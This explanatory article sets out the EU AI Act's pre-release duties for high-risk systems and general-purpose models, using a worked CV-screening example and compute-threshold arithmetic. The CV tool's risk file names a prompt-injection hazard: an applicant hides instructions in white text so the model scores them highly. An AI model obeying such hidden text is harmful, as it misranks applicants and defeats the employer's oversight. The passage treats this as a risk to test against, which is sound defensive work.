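# The EU AI Act's obligations before release and their effect on product launches

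## What does the Act regulate before release, and whom does it bind?

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), usually called the EU AI Act, is a law on the sale and use of artificial intelligence in the EU's 27 member states. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties start in stages until August 2028. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, amended several of the Act's rules and dates in July 2026. Most of the duties apply to companies that develop AI, and these companies must meet many of them before the first European customer gets the product. The Act may therefore affect whether and when AI products launch in Europe.

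Most AI products carry no such duties. When the European Commission, the EU's executive, prepared its proposal for the Act, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements, a figure that still appears in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The estimate is rough and predates the boom in chatbots, which now carry labelling duties. Other EU laws, such as the data protection law GDPR, apply to AI products whether or not the Act does.

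### The product-safety method

EU legislators built the Act on the New Legislative Framework, the 2008 template also used for the EU's safety rules on toys, lifts and medical devices. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that the framework supplies a common vocabulary, procedures for checking products and a system for policing them once they are on sale.

Under this method, the law sets general safety requirements, and the maker has to show that its product meets them. Before selling the product, the maker must test it, compile a technical file, sign a declaration that it meets the law, and attach the CE marking, the two letters seen on toys and electrical goods across Europe. National inspectors check products already on the market, ask for the file, and can have unsafe products withdrawn.

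*An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) describes the process for a high-risk AI system, meaning one subject to the Act's full product-safety duties. The developer first carries out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. It then registers the system in an EU database, signs the declaration of conformity and starts selling the system. Authorities then monitor the system in use. If the developer later changes the system substantially, it must repeat the assessment.

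Most developers therefore need no licence or official approval to launch, and no authority has to approve a chatbot, a language model or a hiring tool before its release. Among the uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, only biometric ones, such as face recognition, can need an assessment by an outside body. A product such as a medical device follows the procedure in its own safety law, which often already requires an outside check. The AI Omnibus states that a high-risk AI component does not by itself add this requirement.

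The method suits AI less well than it suits lifts, because the Act protects fundamental rights, such as freedom from discrimination, as well as health and safety. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) says this combination of product safety and constitutional principle causes part of the uncertainty about how to apply the Act. An engineer can measure whether a lift's brake holds, but whether a hiring tool treats applicants fairly depends partly on the measure of fairness used. The developer usually has to choose that measure before launch, with no authority to confirm the choice. Self-assessment means companies don't have to wait for approval, but they bear the risk of having judged wrongly.

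### What counts as a release, and whose release it is

The Act distinguishes AI systems from AI models. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A model is a component that becomes part of a system once someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. A chatbot, for example, is a system that contains a language model.

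A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and developers can build it into many products. The Act sets no numerical threshold for this, but under guidelines the European Commission (2025) issued in July 2025, a model normally qualifies if its training used more than 10^23 computing operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that a model has the most advanced capabilities and classes it as a systemic-risk model, with heavier duties.

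The provider is the company or body that develops a system or model, or has someone else develop it, and releases it under its own name. The deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. The Act also includes importers and distributors, roles that legislators took from EU product law, as the Austrian telecoms regulator RTR points out. For general-purpose models, the Act regulates only the provider.

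Two events trigger the duties that come before release:

- Placing on the market is the first supply of a system or model in the EU in the course of business, paid or free.
- Putting into service is the supply of a system to a deployer for its first use, or the provider's own first use of it, in the EU and for its intended purpose. It covers a company that builds a tool for itself and never sells it.

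A provider can place a model on the market by offering it through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software use the model, by uploading it for download, or by putting it inside a chatbot on a website or an app in an app store. A free open-source release can also count. Under the Commission's guidelines, so can a model used only inside the company, if that use is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

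Since only a model's first supply matters, how the Act treats a release depends largely on whether the model counts as new. The European Commission treats versions as a single model if one provider derived them all from the same large pre-training run, the main and most expensive phase of training. A company can therefore announce a "new model" that is legally an update of one already on the market, and outsiders may lack the technical details to tell the difference.

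### The two sets of duties

The first set concerns high-risk systems, which come in two groups. A stand-alone system is high-risk only if Annex III of the Act lists its specific use. The annex lists uses in eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. A product-embedded high-risk system is a product covered by one of the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as a medical device, or a safety part of such a product. Providers of both must manage risks, control data quality, document the system and design it so that people can oversee it. These duties start in December 2027 for stand-alone systems and in August 2028 for product-embedded ones.

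The second set of obligations covers general-purpose models and has applied since August 2025. Providers must document the model, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of systemic-risk models must also test for and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A company that builds a high-risk product on its own general-purpose model must meet both sets of obligations.

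The Act also bans some practices. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page lists nine, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. The AI Omnibus added the ninth, which applies from 2 December 2026 and covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Labelling duties require, for example, that chatbots tell people they are dealing with a machine and that software can identify AI-generated content.

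### Why the Act binds companies outside the EU

The Act treats any company that places an AI model or system on the EU market as a provider, even if the company is based in California or China. Before placing a general-purpose model on that market, a company based outside the EU must usually appoint an authorised representative, a person or firm in the EU with a written mandate to handle its duties. The Act also applies to providers and deployers outside the EU if people use their system's output in the EU, so running the software on servers elsewhere does not exempt a company.

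The Commission's guidelines extend this logic along the supply chain. Suppose a US laboratory supplies its model only to an American software company, which builds it into an app and sells the app in Europe. The model then counts as placed on the EU market on the day the app is, and the laboratory is its provider. The laboratory can avoid this only by excluding EU distribution and use "in a clear and unequivocal way". If it has done so and the software company sells the app in Europe anyway, the software company becomes the provider of a model it did not train and would have to document it. The rule gives a laboratory that does not want the duties a reason to exclude the EU in its contracts, and gives its customers a reason to comply with the exclusion. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but its *General FAQ* acknowledges that they do not bind the courts. Only the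 EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

### Who supervises, and who writes the details

The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models for the whole EU, while national market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) describes this national supervision as the usual arrangement for product law. The AI Omnibus gave the AI Office supervision of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with exceptions such as medical devices and critical infrastructure, and of systems that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines. The developer of a leading chatbot will therefore deal mainly with the AI Office, and a small maker of hiring software with a national authority.

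Notified bodies are independent organisations that member states authorise to carry out conformity assessments. If a system the AI Office supervises needs an outside assessment, the AI Office is responsible for it. This is the closest the Act comes to official pre-approval, though the Commission must pass the work to a notified body, which the provider pays.

The Act's requirements are broad, and harmonised standards are meant to give engineers something more exact to test against. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, drafts these standards, and each takes legal effect when the EU cites it in its Official Journal. A provider that follows a cited standard gains a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities start by assuming its system meets the requirements the standard covers. Providers may use other methods, but they must then justify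 them. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) reported in January 2026 that JTC 21 had missed its original 2025 target and was still working on the standards. The paper also warns that a certificate under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, which some companies already hold, is no substitute. That standard covers how an organisation manages AI, whereas the Act requires evidence about each product.

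Providers of general-purpose models can sign a voluntary Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, which gives them a recognised way to show that they meet their duties. Providers that don't sign must persuade the Commission that their own methods are adequate. The AI Omnibus states that such codes give no presumption of conformity, so signing the Code offers less legal protection than following a harmonised standard.

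### An example with three companies

Suppose a US laboratory releases a large language model, a Dutch firm builds a CV-screening tool on it, and a German employer uses the tool to sort job applications, all after 2 December 2027, when the duties for hiring tools start to apply.

| Company | Role | Event | What it owes before the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| US laboratory | Provider of a general-purpose model | First supply of the model in the EU | Technical documentation, information for firms that build on the model, copyright policy, training summary, EU representative; for a systemic-risk model, also risk assessment and safeguards |
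| Dutch firm | Provider of a stand-alone high-risk system | First supply of the tool in the EU | Its own conformity assessment, declaration, CE marking, registration, instructions for use |
| German employer | Deployer | First use of the tool on applicants | Competent staff to oversee the tool, arrangements to inform applicants |

The laboratory's duties begin on the day it opens the model to EU customers, whether or not anyone uses the model for hiring. If the model is large enough to count as a systemic-risk model, however, the laboratory must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 training operations, or of learning that it will pass them, which can happen well before release.

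The Dutch firm is responsible for the whole tool, including the model inside it, although the laboratory trained the model and the firm may know little about how. The Act, as amended by the AI Omnibus, therefore requires the two companies to sign a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and help that the laboratory will give. A supplier of a general-purpose model must make such an agreement even if it releases the model under an open-source licence. The firm's launch date can thus depend on documents that only the laboratory can provide.

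Fine-tuning the model on a collection of CVs would not normally make the Dutch firm a model provider as well. Under the Commission's guidelines, the firm becomes one only if it changes the model significantly, and the indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into the original. If the firm cannot find out or estimate the original figure for a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24, which is far more than a CV tool would need.

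The employer releases nothing and has no conformity assessment to do. If it builds its own screening tool on the laboratory's API instead of using the Dutch firm's, it becomes a provider. Its own first use of the tool then counts as putting into service, and it must meet all the obligations in the Dutch firm's row before it screens any applications. If the laboratory sells a CV-screening tool under its own name, it has both the model duties and the high-risk duties, and the AI Office supervises both. The German authorities would still supervise the employer that uses the tool.

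## What must the maker of a high-risk system do before selling it?

The Dutch firm in the example above must first establish whether its CV-screening tool is high-risk. If it is, the firm must complete a series of duties, from a risk file to an entry in an EU database, before supplying its first customer. The AI Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed several of these rules. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the text of the Act.

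### Which systems are high-risk

Whether Annex III covers a stand-alone system depends on the system's intended purpose. The provider largely determines that purpose through what it writes in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A company that sells a text summariser normally has no high-risk duties, but it takes them on if it recommends the product in its brochure for filtering job applications. Annex III lists specific uses, including monitoring exams for cheating, pricing life or health insurance, and credit scoring, but not detecting financial fraud.

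A system with a listed use can still escape the classification if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. Article 6(3) allows this only if the system is meant to do at least one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs into a single format
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished
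- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepare the ground for an assessment, for example by translating applications

The exemption is never available to a system that profiles people. The GDPR defines profiling as the automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict how well they will perform at work. A tool that ranks job applicants does this, so it is high-risk even if a recruiter reads every CV afterwards. Without this rule, the maker of almost any scoring tool could call it preparatory because a person makes the final decision, even though in practice the score may determine who gets an interview.

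A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before release, give the document to national authorities on request, and register itself and the system in the EU database. The AI Omnibus kept the registration requirement but shortened the entry. The provider must still name the condition it relies on, but no longer has to summarise its grounds or list the member states where it sells the system. An outsider can learn from the entry that a company claims its system performs a narrow procedural task, but not why the company thinks so.

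A product or safety component covered by an Annex I law is high-risk only if that law also requires an outside body to check the product. The AI Omnibus narrowed this condition, so the check must now concern health and safety. A check that covers only radio interference no longer makes the AI in a connected device high-risk. The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component now counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Software that only makes a product more efficient or convenient does not count, unless its failure would be dangerous. In a lift, software that predicts which floor will call next would probably not count, but software that stops the doors closing on a passenger would.

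### Risk management and the test before release

The CV tool is high-risk because it ranks people for jobs. The firm starts with risk management under Article 9, which requires it to identify and evaluate the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to adopt measures against them. It must consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups. It must continue this process for as long as the system is in use, drawing on data from customers. The firm only has to address risks that it can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, so it need not correct every form of discrimination in the labour market.

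The firm's first risk file might list four hazards. The tool could rank women lower because their CVs more often show career breaks. It could undervalue foreign qualifications. Recruiters could reject everybody below a certain score without reading further. An applicant could hide instructions in white text so that the language model awards a high score. The Act requires the firm first to remove or reduce each hazard through design as far as is technically feasible, then to control what remains, and then to inform and, where appropriate, train its customers. The remaining risk must be "acceptable", both for each hazard and overall.

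The firm must also test the tool before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" it has set in advance. Setting them in advance keeps the firm from picking whichever measure the finished tool passes.

Suppose the firm collects past applications that experienced recruiters have graded, and selects those of 500 men and 500 women whom the recruiters judged suitable. It sets two thresholds, both invented for this example. The tool must shortlist at least 85% of suitable applicants. The shortlisting rates for suitable men and suitable women must also differ by no more than 5 percentage points, with the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference inside that limit.

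| Test | Suitable men shortlisted | Suitable women shortlisted | Gap | Upper end of the 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 460 of 500 (92%) | 420 of 500 (84%) | 8 points | 12.0 points | Fails |
| After a redesign | 450 of 500 (90%) | 440 of 500 (88%) | 2 points | 5.9 points | Fails |
| Redesigned tool, fresh and larger sample | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 880 of 1,000 (88%) | 2 points | 4.7 points | Passes |

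All three tests meet the 85% threshold. The first fails on the gap. The firm finds that the tool penalises career breaks and corrects the fault. The second fails only because the sample is small. Its margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10/500 + 0.88 × 0.12/500), or about 3.9 points, so the true gap could be nearly 6 points. With twice as many graded applicants, the margin falls to 2.7 points. The tool does not change between the second and third tests, but the firm has to find and grade another set of applications, and such work can delay a launch.

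### Why the Act sets no pass mark

The Act requires "appropriate" accuracy, "sufficiently representative" data and "acceptable" residual risk, but it gives no figure for any of them, so nothing in it requires the firm to choose 5 points rather than 2 or 15.

The objection is that the provider both sets the test and decides whether its system passes. A rival with a 15-point threshold could have launched the first version of the tool with the same CE marking. The choice of measure matters as much as the threshold. The firm compares only applicants whom recruiters judged suitable. If the recruiters had approved 30% of the men and 20% of the women, a tool that passes this test could still shortlist a much smaller share of women overall. And if the recruiters were biased, the test treats their biased judgments as correct.

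In the Act's defence, no single accuracy figure would suit every system it covers. Missing a tumour does very different harm from overlooking a good job applicant, and an error rate that is excellent in one task may be reckless in another. A fixed limit would also become outdated quickly, and firms might stop improving once they met it. The Act still constrains the provider's choice. The technical documentation must explain why the metrics suit the system, the instructions must state its accuracy, and an authority can request the documentation and reject the reasoning. The Act also tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods.

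This is a good argument against one number for all systems, but it is less help to a firm that wants to know before launch whether an inspector will accept 5 points. Harmonised standards could narrow the uncertainty, but they are late. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that drafters finished a draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission ahead of a public enquiry. The draft covers fundamental rights as well as health and safety. It gives guidance on how to identify and reduce risks over a system's whole life, but may still leave the provider to choose the number.

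### Data, documents and design

Article 10 requires the data for training, validation and testing to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also suit the setting in which customers will use the system. A hiring tool trained on American CVs may misread a German apprenticeship, so its maker needs job applications from the countries where it plans to sell the tool.

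The provider must also examine its data for bias and correct what it finds. Checking for bias related to ethnic origin or disability can require personal data that the GDPR protects especially strictly. Article 4a, which the AI Omnibus inserted, permits the use of such data where strictly necessary, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. The provider may not pass the data to anyone else, and must delete it once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The original Act gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems, and the AI Omnibus extended it to deployers and to other AI systems and models. Article 4a already applies, so the provider can begin its bias checks before the high-risk duties start.

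The technical documentation has to exist before release and must show that the system meets the requirements. Annex IV lists the contents, which include:

- the system's logic and main design choices, including trade-offs between requirements
- the origin of the data, and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned them
- the computing resources used in development
- the test results, in reports that the responsible people have dated and signed
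- the risk management system and the plan for monitoring the product after release

The provider must keep the file available to authorities for ten years. Small and medium-sized firms may use a simplified form that the Commission has to produce. The AI Omnibus extends this option to somewhat larger firms, called "small mid-caps".

The system must be designed to record events automatically, so that the firm or an inspector can later trace what happened. For the CV tool, a useful log would show which version scored which application, and when. The provider must keep any logs it controls for at least six months.

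The instructions to the customer must state what the system is for, how accurate it is and in what circumstances it may create risks. They must also give its performance for particular groups where appropriate, so the Dutch firm would probably have to include the 90% and 88% figures from its last test.

Human oversight is also partly a design duty. The person in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider must also take account of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's recommendation too readily. The firm could show the evidence behind each score and let recruiters reorder the list. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

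Article 15 requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The system must withstand errors and manipulation, including poisoned training data and inputs crafted to mislead the model. The hidden white text in the risk file is an example of such an input, so the firm should test for it. Under the AI Omnibus, a product that meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

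Finally, the provider needs a quality management system, a set of written procedures covering at least 13 subjects, including design control, testing, data management, incident reporting and managers' responsibilities. The level of detail depends on the provider's size, and the AI Omnibus extended a simplified version, previously reserved for the smallest firms, to all small and medium-sized ones. Banks and other financial institutions can rely largely on the governance rules they already follow. Because these procedures belong to the company rather than to one product, a second high-risk product should need less preparation than the first.

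### Who checks the system

Once the product and its documents are ready, the provider needs a conformity assessment. The type of system determines who carries it out.

| System | Who carries out the assessment |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone system for a non-biometric use, such as hiring, education or credit | The provider |
| Stand-alone biometric system | The provider or a notified body, at the provider's choice, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own common specifications; otherwise a notified body |
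| Product under Section A of Annex I, such as a medical device or lift | Whoever the product's own safety law prescribes, with the AI requirements added to the check |
| Product under Section B of Annex I, such as a car, aircraft or machine | Whoever the product's own law prescribes, with AI requirements only as far as that law includes them |

The Dutch firm assesses itself under Annex VI, and no outside body has to approve the assessment. The firm verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines the technical documentation to see whether the tool meets the requirements, and checks that its development process and monitoring plan match the documentation. A firm that has done the earlier work properly should find little new in these steps. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to hiring tools and other stand-alone systems if notified bodies have the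 capacity.

A provider of emotion recognition or face recognition software may face a much more thorough check, in which a notified body examines the documentation and can demand more evidence or run its own tests. The body can also obtain the training data and, when other means have failed, access to the trained model. If the training data fall short, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. A certificate for a stand-alone system lasts at most four years, and the provider needs a reassessment to extend it. Biometric providers cannot choose self-assessment while harmonised standards and common specifications are both missing. When the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, a market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

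### Medical devices, machinery and other regulated products

The maker of an AI system that reads X-rays follows the procedure for medical devices. The notified body that checks the device also checks the quality management system and whether the device meets the AI requirements. The maker prepares one technical file and one declaration for both laws. Notified bodies that already work under a Section A law may assess AI under certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

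Some product laws let manufacturers skip a check by an outside assessor, called a notified body, if they follow harmonised standards. The AI Omnibus keeps this option for products that contain high-risk AI, but only if the manufacturer has applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements. A manufacturer with no such standards to follow could therefore still need the outside check.

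The AI Omnibus made its largest sectoral change to machinery. Under the original Act, the maker of an AI-controlled industrial robot would have had to comply with both the AI Act and the EU's Machinery Regulation. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I, which already included cars, trains, ships and aircraft, so most of the AI Act no longer applies to machines directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Robot makers will still have to manage risks, control data and keep documentation, but under one law and one procedure.

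Medical devices, toys and lifts remain in Section A. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where these sectors' own laws already give equal or better protection, and it may limit the AI Act's duties in those areas. It must also publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on combining the two sets of paperwork. Until then, a device maker planning a launch for late 2028 can't be sure which duties it can drop.

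### Declaration, marking and registration

After a successful assessment, the provider signs the EU declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for compliance. It then attaches the CE marking. For software the marking is digital, and the Dutch firm could place it on the tool's login page.

The firm's last step is to register itself and the tool in the EU database. The entry describes the tool's purpose, the data it uses and its basic logic, and names the member states where the firm sells it. The firm must also upload the declaration and the instructions for use. The Act does not require the entry to be approved, so the firm can start selling as soon as it has registered. Systems for police, migration and border control go into a non-public section, and safety systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers. Systems embedded in products need not be registered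 unless their use is also on the Annex III list. A provider from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative before it supplies a high-risk system.

### When an update needs a new assessment

The Act requires a new assessment only after a substantial modification. Article 3 defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose. A full assessment after every change would be unworkable for software companies, which may change their products every week.

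Correcting a spelling mistake in the CV tool's menu therefore doesn't require a new assessment. Extending the tool from hiring to promotion decisions changes its purpose, so the firm would have to assess it again. Retraining the tool every month on new applications falls between these cases, because it could affect the tool's accuracy or fairness. The firm can avoid repeated assessments by planning the retraining in advance. The Act expressly allows this for systems that keep learning after release, and its general definition of a substantial modification also excludes planned changes. The firm's technical documentation would have to describe in detail what will change and how each version will stay compliant, for example by passing the same 5-point test. A vague statement that the firm may improve its product is unlikely to be enough.

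The language model inside the tool is harder to plan for. If the US laboratory withdraws the version the firm tested, the firm has to switch to another, which could change every ranking. The firm could specify in advance which tests a replacement model must pass, but it is unclear how broad a plan authorities will accept. A cautious firm might insist on a fixed model version in its contract and replace it rarely. European customers would then get improved models later, even though no authority had delayed them.

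A firm that assesses itself can repeat the checks on its own schedule, so a new assessment is less of an obstacle. A provider certified by a notified body must tell that body about any intended change that could affect the system's compliance or intended purpose, and the body decides whether a new assessment is necessary. If a customer or another company makes a substantial modification, it becomes the provider and takes over the duties.

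### What some customers must do before use

Some deployers must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a stand-alone high-risk system. Article 27 applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It does not apply to critical infrastructure systems. The German employer in the example has no such duty because it is an ordinary private company, but a city council that bought the same tool would.

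The council would have to describe how it will use the tool, how often and for how long, and which groups the tool is likely to affect. It would also have to identify the specific risks to those groups, say who will oversee the tool, and set out what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It must send the results to the market surveillance authority but need not wait for approval. As a public authority, it must also register its use of the tool, and it may not use a high-risk system that the provider has failed to register.

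The AI Omnibus lets deployers reuse relevant parts of the data protection impact assessment that the GDPR may already require in their fundamental rights impact assessment. The AI Office must develop a template questionnaire for the fundamental rights assessment, and the Omnibus requires it to allow this reuse where relevant. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, traced the origins of the duty to carry out this assessment and proposed the main elements of a model template.

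*Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), from the Spanish consumer federation CECU, criticises the duty for its limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards. Comparing the council with the private employer supports the first complaint, since a rejected applicant loses the same opportunity in either case. The EU's fundamental rights agency, FRA, interviewed providers, deployers and experts in several countries for a 2025 report on assessing such risks. Its director, Sirpa Rautio, argues that these assessments are good for business because they create legal certainty, which is plausible but not a measured effect.

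The assessment can delay a customer's first use of a product, but it does not delay when the provider may sell it. Providers still have a reason to prepare for it, because in similar cases a deployer may rely on an assessment the provider has already made. A firm that supplies one with its tool could spare a city council, for example, much of the work.

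## What must the developer of a general-purpose model do before releasing it?

The Dutch firm in the earlier example has duties because of what its tool does, while the US laboratory that trained the underlying model has duties regardless of how its customers use the model. How heavy the laboratory's duties are depends mainly on how much computing went into training. Providers of systemic-risk models have the heaviest duties. They must test whether the model could help cause large-scale harm, such as a chemical attack, and decide whether the risk is low enough to release the model.

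### What every provider owes

The European Commission's *Article 53* page sets out four duties:

- Technical documentation, covering how the provider trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found. The provider keeps it ready for the AI Office and national authorities, which can ask for it.
- Information for firms that build on the model. It must let them understand what the model can and cannot do and meet their own duties under the Act, though the provider may protect trade secrets.
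- A copyright policy. EU law lets companies mine works they can lawfully access unless the rightsholder has reserved its rights, and the policy must ensure that the provider detects and respects such reservations.
- A public summary of the training content, on a template from the AI Office.

Article 54 adds the EU representative for providers based elsewhere. A developer can write most of these documents while training is still running.

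Copyright is harder to leave until the end, because a developer that ignored a rights holder's reservation cannot easily remove the work from a trained model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) excuse providers from retraining models released before 2 August 2025 if retraining is impossible or disproportionately burdensome, as long as they disclose and justify not doing it. The guidelines make no such exception for newer models.

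### The open-source exemption

Unless its model is classed as posing systemic risk, a provider that releases it under a free and open-source licence does not have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for other firms, or appoint an EU representative. The provider must still have the copyright policy and publish the training-data summary, because publishing a model reveals little about the data used to train it.

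The European Commission reads "open-source" more narrowly than many companies do. Anyone must be able to obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. A research-only licence does not qualify, nor does one that requires a separate agreement once a product passes a certain number of monthly users. A provider also loses the exemption if people can reach the model only through its own paid or advertising-funded website, or if it collects personal data in exchange for access and uses that data for anything other than security. It may sell optional support, require credit, and forbid uses that would seriously endanger public safety or fundamental rights. It must publish the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), its architecture and information on how to use it.

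### Working out the training computation

The threshold of 10^23 training operations is only an indicator that a model is general-purpose. The Commission chose it because developers typically use about that much computing to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 operations, and a model below the threshold can still qualify if it is unusually versatile.

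For many language models, a developer can estimate the computing from two numbers:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and pieces of words that the model processes. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The formula suits dense models, which use every parameter to process every token. The first two rows below show real models that the guidelines describe without naming, and the other two show invented ones.

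| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Likely status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 | Below both thresholds |
| 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 3.7 × 10^23 | General-purpose |
| 100 billion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10^24 | General-purpose |
| 100 billion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 | Presumed systemic-risk |

The model with 100 billion parameters reaches the upper threshold of 10^25 operations after training on about 16.7 trillion tokens. A developer can also calculate training compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. The guidelines' worked example assumes that an H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second and runs at half of that. At that rate, 10,000 chips would reach 10^25 operations in a little over 23 days.

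Whether a model crosses the 10^25 threshold can depend on which computing counts. The provider must add up all the computing that improved the model, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, even data it later discarded. Suppose the laboratory with the 9 × 10^24 model uses it to generate 6 trillion tokens of training data and then trains it on the best tenth. Generating the data takes about 1.2 × 10^24 operations, at two per parameter per token, and the extra training takes 0.36 × 10^24. The total is now about 1.06 × 10^25, so the model is presumed to pose systemic risk.

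Compute used for safety evaluations and failed experiments does not count towards the threshold. When a developer distils a larger "parent" model into a smaller one, the compute used to train the parent does not count towards the smaller model's total, so the smaller model can be highly capable and still fall below the threshold. Estimates need only be accurate to within 30%, so a developer that reports 9 × 10^24 in good faith could have a true figure of up to 1.17 × 10^25.

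### An ageing threshold

Legislators settled on the 10^25 threshold in 2023, when only a handful of models came near it. In a statement published alongside the Code's safety rules in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting say they assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. They warned in July 2025 that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to update it.

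Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, to spare their own developers. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act. A review was among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relays a report on an internal note. By April the Commission had still not committed to a change, although Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold in the coming months. The AI Omnibus left the threshold at 10^25, as shown in the amended Act as of 27 July 2026, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces.

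A developer whose model is above the compute threshold can argue that it is not a systemic-risk model. A model meets the legal test for systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, a standard that rises as the field advances. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations might have been among the leaders in 2024 and be far behind them now. The developer has to supply evidence, such as benchmark scores, and may not rely on its safeguards, because the European Commission considers that a model with good safeguards still poses the risk. The duties continue while the Commission considers the case, so the procedure is of little use to a developer that starts it close to launch. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic-risk model if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

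### When a company modifies someone else's model

Most firms can modify a model without coming near the limit, which is a third of the original training computation. For the model trained on 20 trillion tokens, a third is 4 × 10^24 operations, enough to train it on another 6.7 trillion tokens. If the Dutch firm fine-tuned this model on 50 billion tokens of job applications, it would use 3 × 10^22 operations, or 0.25% of the original computation.

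The rule works less well when the original developer keeps its figures secret. If the model is not a systemic-risk one and the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original computation, the limit becomes a third of 10^23. For the model trained on 15 trillion tokens, a firm that knows the original computation can fine-tune on up to 5 trillion tokens without becoming a provider, but a firm that cannot establish it reaches the limit at about 56 billion, roughly a ninetieth as many.

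A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it added. But if the original was a systemic-risk model, the modifier takes on all the systemic-risk duties for the new version.

The European Commission accepts that few modifications are now large enough to count as new models. Computing power is also a poor measure of some dangerous changes, since training a model to stop refusing harmful requests takes very little of it. But the one-third computing threshold is only an indicator, so the Commission could in principle treat a small but dangerous modification as a new model.

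### From the Act's duties to the Code of Practice

Article 55 adds duties for systemic-risk models. Developers must evaluate these models, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, and must secure both the model and its infrastructure. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* quotes a definition that limits systemic risks to those that are specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale.

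These duties take up half a page, which is too little detail for a developer to plan a test programme. The detail is in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter sets out ten commitments (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called that chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects leading developers to test and secure their models. A company that has not signed the Code can justify its own methods by comparing them with the Code's measures.

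A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, a company-wide document that explains how it assesses risks and which safeguards it will add as its models become more capable. It then takes each model through the steps below before release.

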